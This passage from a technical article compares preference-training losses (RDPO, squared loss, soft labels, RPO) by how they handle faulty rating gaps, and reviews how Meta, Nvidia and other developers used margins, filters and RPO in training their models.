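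That improvement has limited relevance to rating gaps because much of it may come from α, which strongly affects a query's average score but cancels when we subtract one score from another. A loss based on g is affected only by τ, which ranged from 0.86 to 2.72 over the middle 90% of queries in one test collection. If the close pair came from a prompt with τ = 2.72 and the wide pair from one with τ = 0.86, their calibrated gaps would be 1.36 and 2.58, so the wide pair's gap would be about twice the close pair's instead of six times. Schmidt and colleagues suggest applying the method to judgements of chatbots, but have not tested it there.

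### Which losses tolerate which faults

The losses respond differently to these faults. The table compares RDPO, the squared loss and the soft-label loss.

| Fault in the ratings | RDPO | Squared loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gaps wrong by the same factor | tuning β₁ corrects it | tuning η corrects it | tuning γ corrects it |
| Gaps stretched for some raters or prompts | small effect at first | large effect | moderate effect |
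| Gaps too small near the top of the scale | weaker emphasis | holds the model back | holds the model back gently |
| Random errors with an average of zero | can strengthen wrong labels | average out | pull targets towards a tie |
| A few very large errors | bounded gradients | very large gradients | bounded gradients |

A wrong overall scale is the easiest fault to correct, because most of these losses have a setting that multiplies every gap. ML-RDPO has no such setting, so a developer has to rescale the ratings first.

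Stretched rating gaps are harder to correct because no single multiplier suits every rater. If one rater's scores are three times as spread out as another's, a true gap of 1 appears as 3. At the start of training, this raises the gradient from 2 to 6 under the squared loss, from 0.23 to 0.45 under soft labels with γ = 1, and from 0.73 to 0.95 under RDPO with β/β₁ = 1. The effect on the final model can be larger because the target or threshold triples under all three losses. Dividing each rater's scores by their standard deviation helps, but correcting for differences between prompts requires something like the shared questions in search.

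Margin losses have an advantage when a judge compresses ratings near the top of the scale. Suppose two excellent responses should have a gap of 2, but the judge rates them only 0.5 apart. When the policy gap reaches the correct value of 2, the squared loss pushes it back down with a gradient of 3, and the soft-label loss does so with a gradient of 0.26. RDPO, a margin loss, still pushes the gap up, with a weight of 0.18.

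The squared loss has an advantage over soft labels when rating errors are random. Suppose a true gap of 3 appears as 0 half the time and as 6 the other half. Over many similar pairs, the best policy gap under the squared loss is the average, 3. Under soft labels, the target probabilities are 0.5 and 0.998, which average 0.749 and give a policy gap of only 1.1. In RDPO, rating errors are most harmful when the ratings also determine the label. If two responses are equally good but one is rated 2 points higher by mistake, the mistaken label starts with a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.5 in DPO.

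When ratings put two responses in the wrong order and the preference labels come from those ratings, neither a different loss nor calibration corrects the order. The remedies are a better judge, several independent ratings of each response, or labels from another source.

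## What model developers report

The technical reports that companies often publish with new models show which losses developers were willing to use in large, expensive training runs. They are weaker evidence of what caused an improvement, because developers usually change the data, the loss and the amount of training together, and rarely repeat a large run with only one of them changed.

### The margin in Llama 2

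Meta used a margin to train the reward models for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and labelled their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). They produced more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 batches. The loss was −log σ(d − m), where d is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and m is the margin set by the strength label. This is a margin loss with d in place of the policy gap h.

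Meta tried a set of smaller margins and a set of larger ones on its helpfulness reward model. Accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small margin, m | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large margin, m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
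| Accuracy with no margin (%) | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Accuracy with small margin (%) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Accuracy with large margin (%) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest preferences but by only 0.4 points overall. Meta held out 1,000 pairs per batch, or 14,000 at most, so the standard error of each overall figure is at least 0.4 points. Meta tested all three models on the same pairs, so the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than this standard error suggests. The gain was largest on clearly different responses, where Meta considered accuracy most important for improving the chat model.

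As a side effect, the margin split the reward model's scores into two clusters at the extremes, and the larger margin split them further. Meta warned that this could matter for PPO, which uses the size of the reward. It mattered less for rejection sampling, the only method Meta used in the early rounds, because that method just keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. Such a reward model would also be a poor source of ratings for a gap-matching loss, because most rating gaps would be either very small or very large and would add little information to a plain preference label.

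### The filter in Llama 3

Meta removed the margin from the reward model's loss for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites "diminishing improvements after data scaling" as the reason but gives no figures. Meta also switched to DPO for the language model itself, again without a margin.

Annotators still graded the strength of each preference on four levels, but Meta used the grades to select data. For both the reward model and DPO, it kept only pairs in which the preferred response was "significantly better" or "better". If annotators called the wide pair "better" and the close pair "slightly better", the wide pair would start with DPO's usual weight of 0.5 and the close pair would have no weight.

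After this filter, Llama 2's large margins would give the two remaining labels almost equal initial gradient weights, 0.95 and 0.88, so the margin would make little difference. The filter may therefore be part of the reason the margin stopped helping, along with the growth in data.

Filtering out pairs with weak preferences discards more data as models improve. During Llama 2's development, the share of near ties rose sharply from batch to batch because both responses were increasingly good. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts harder after each round. It also had annotators improve some preferred responses, either by editing them directly or by prompting the model with feedback. The edited version then ranked above both originals.

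Meta changed the DPO loss to address other problems. It excluded formatting tokens, which appear in both responses, because the loss would otherwise both raise and lower their probability. It also added a term, with a weight of 0.2, that rewards imitating the preferred response, partly to prevent likelihood displacement. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

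### Comparing Meta's experience with results on small models

Meta's experience seems at odds with the results of Viano and colleagues, whose RDPO, which also subtracts a margin, beat DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But Meta measured how accurately a reward model ranks responses, while Viano and colleagues measured how often a judge prefers a language model's answers. A margin could affect one of these without affecting the other.

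The amount of data also differs. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts, while Meta had already collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. Meta's report that the benefit shrank fits the theory behind RDPO, which predicts the largest advantage when pairs are scarce. But a margin does not always help when data is scarce. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, which had fewer than 10,000 prompts, reward models scored the same with or without a margin.

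Another possibility is that preference training adds less to larger models. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a moderate benefit from DPO for an 8-billion-parameter model. Its MT-bench score rose from 8.18 to 8.27 and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 56.4 to 58.7, but its Big Bench score fell from 44.6 to 43.0. For the larger versions the improvement was negligible, and the developers released them without DPO. If DPO adds little, a refinement of DPO has little room to help. Yet Meta found DPO worthwhile for a 405-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not determine whether DPO helps.

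Weak tuning of the DPO baseline may also explain part of RDPO's lead. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tune DPO and RDPO equally well and train both on growing subsets of a large data set.

### RPO in Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia used rating gaps in the loss for the language model itself. It applied RPO, its soft-label loss, in the last stage of training Nemotron-4 340B, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

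According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, Nvidia first used a language model to compare responses, then switched to its own reward model, which was much better at telling similar responses apart. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, the reward model picked the better response 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model. The reward model also scored each response, so Nvidia could get rating gaps without extra work.

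In the DPO stage, Nvidia trained on 160,000 pairs selected for high-quality preferred responses. The probabilities of both responses still fell, and long training tended to improve one benchmark at the expense of another. Nvidia attributed part of the problem to DPO not accounting for the size of the rating gap. It then used RPO to train on 300,000 pairs, selected with a looser quality filter. RPO ran for three rounds, each using the previous round's model as both the starting point and the reference model, so, as in REBEL, the finite targets did not limit the total policy gap.

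| Benchmark | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench (conversation) | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

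Every score was higher after three rounds of RPO than after DPO, and IFEval rose by more than 16 points in the first round. But the RPO stage also had nearly twice as many pairs, a different filter, a better starting model and a reference model that changed each round. Without a run of DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, we cannot tell how much the rating gaps contributed. Later experiments by Sun and colleagues give reason to doubt that they contributed much. Three rounds of plain DPO with fresh responses also brought large gains, and RPO did no better than DPO when both used the same data.

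For some prompts, such as mathematics problems, a known answer or a program determined which response was preferred. Even for these prompts, the printed RPO formula takes its target from the reward model. If the reward model gave a wrong answer the higher score, RPO would train the model towards that answer, whereas DPO would follow the correct label.

### Nvidia's later models

Nvidia still used RPO in May 2025 for two of the three models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). The smallest, Nano, went through two rounds of RPO on existing pairs. The second round targeted instruction following, and Nano's IFEval score ended at 82.1 with its reasoning mode off, up from 69.9 after supervised fine-tuning. This gain from targeted data makes it more plausible that new data also explains much of Nemotron-4 340B's IFEval gain.

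The middle model, Super, has 49 billion parameters and was trained with online RPO, with a reward model scoring new responses. Two iterations of 500 steps raised its Arena-Hard score from 69.1 to 88.1. Its scores on all the other benchmarks except IFEval also improved.

The settings for Super suggest that RPO in effect gave each pair a fixed weight that increased with its rating gap, instead of working as a gap-matching loss. Nvidia multiplied rating gaps by η = 3 and set β to 0.00001. If β has its usual role in the formula, the target policy gap is 1.5 for the close pair, and reaching it would require the log-odds of the preferred response to rise by 150,000. That is an average of 150 per token over 1,000 tokens, far beyond any realistic change. The policy gap therefore stays near zero, and each pair keeps its initial gradient, 0.32 for the close pair and 0.50 for the wide pair.

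For Ultra, the largest model, Nvidia replaced RPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and gave no reason. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards.

By August 2025, the pipeline in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) no longer included RPO. Nvidia used DPO to improve tool calling, with successful attempts as preferred responses and failed attempts as rejected ones. A program checked whether each attempt left a database in the correct state, so there was no rating gap to use. For chat, Nvidia used GRPO with a reward model.

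The next model also dropped DPO because, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable performance. Nvidia still tested DPO as a low-compute way to stop the model from calling unavailable tools. After 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 8.3% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. The labels depended on correct answers and tool use, again without ratings.

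Nemotron 3 Nano still uses judgements of preference strength, as training data for its reward model. The reward model takes two responses, reasons about them, scores each from 1 to 5 and rates the comparison from 1 to 6. During training, its reward falls in proportion to the distance between its ratings and the human ones, which treats the steps on each scale as equal. GRPO then uses the reward model's scores as rewards for training the language model.

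Arithmetic on scores can easily distort a gap, as the method for breaking ties shows. If both responses score 4 and the comparison grade is 2 in favour of the first, the formula changes the scores to 5.5 and 2.5. The tied pair then has a gap of 3, while a pair scored 4 and 3 keeps a gap of 1.

Nvidia's reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) began with tasks whose answers a program can check, moved on to software engineering and ended with RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added distillation from several specialist teachers. In this method, the student model generates a response, and training raises the probability of each token to which the teacher assigns a higher probability than the student does. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports training a model for local use with RLHF, then with GRPO on agent tasks.

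The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has neither a DPO nor an RPO stage. Preference data affect the larger model, Super, mainly through one teacher model, which Nvidia trained for chat with RLHF. A reward model compared each of this teacher's responses with a fixed response from another company's model and averaged its scores over several criteria. The chat teacher then supplied the training signal for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second.

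### Choosing pairs by the models that wrote them

Other developers of open models have kept DPO but create the quality gap when they build the data. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, for example, paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one. Lambert links this to delta learning, the theory that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

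The approach resembles Meta's filter, since both supply DPO with clear preferences and then treat all pairs equally. But the stronger model sometimes writes the worse response, and without ratings the loss cannot give that pair less weight. Lambert also concludes that the choice of DPO-style algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data, which would explain why developers have put more effort into selecting pairs than into changing the loss.

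### The place of preference losses in late 2026

Preference losses now account for a small part of post-training at the largest companies. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The estimates for the later quarters are projections, and the figures do not separate preference training from other post-training.

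Figures for individual models show the same shift. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 (released in January 2025), at least 1.7 times as many for Beam (October 2026), and, by Lambert's estimate, about four times as many for Inkling 2 Small (November 2026). Much of this time goes into generating responses, so reinforcement learning's share of the actual computation is smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

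Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for a loss that uses rating gaps, because GRPO and PPO already use numerical rewards. On tasks with a checkable answer, the reward doesn't require a human or AI rater.

DPO still has the advantage of needing little compute. Nvidia's 50-step experiment, for example, used at most 6,400 pairs. Lambert's textbook still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO-style training on synthetic preferences. Losses that use rating gaps are therefore most relevant to developers with limited compute and a data set that already contains ratings.
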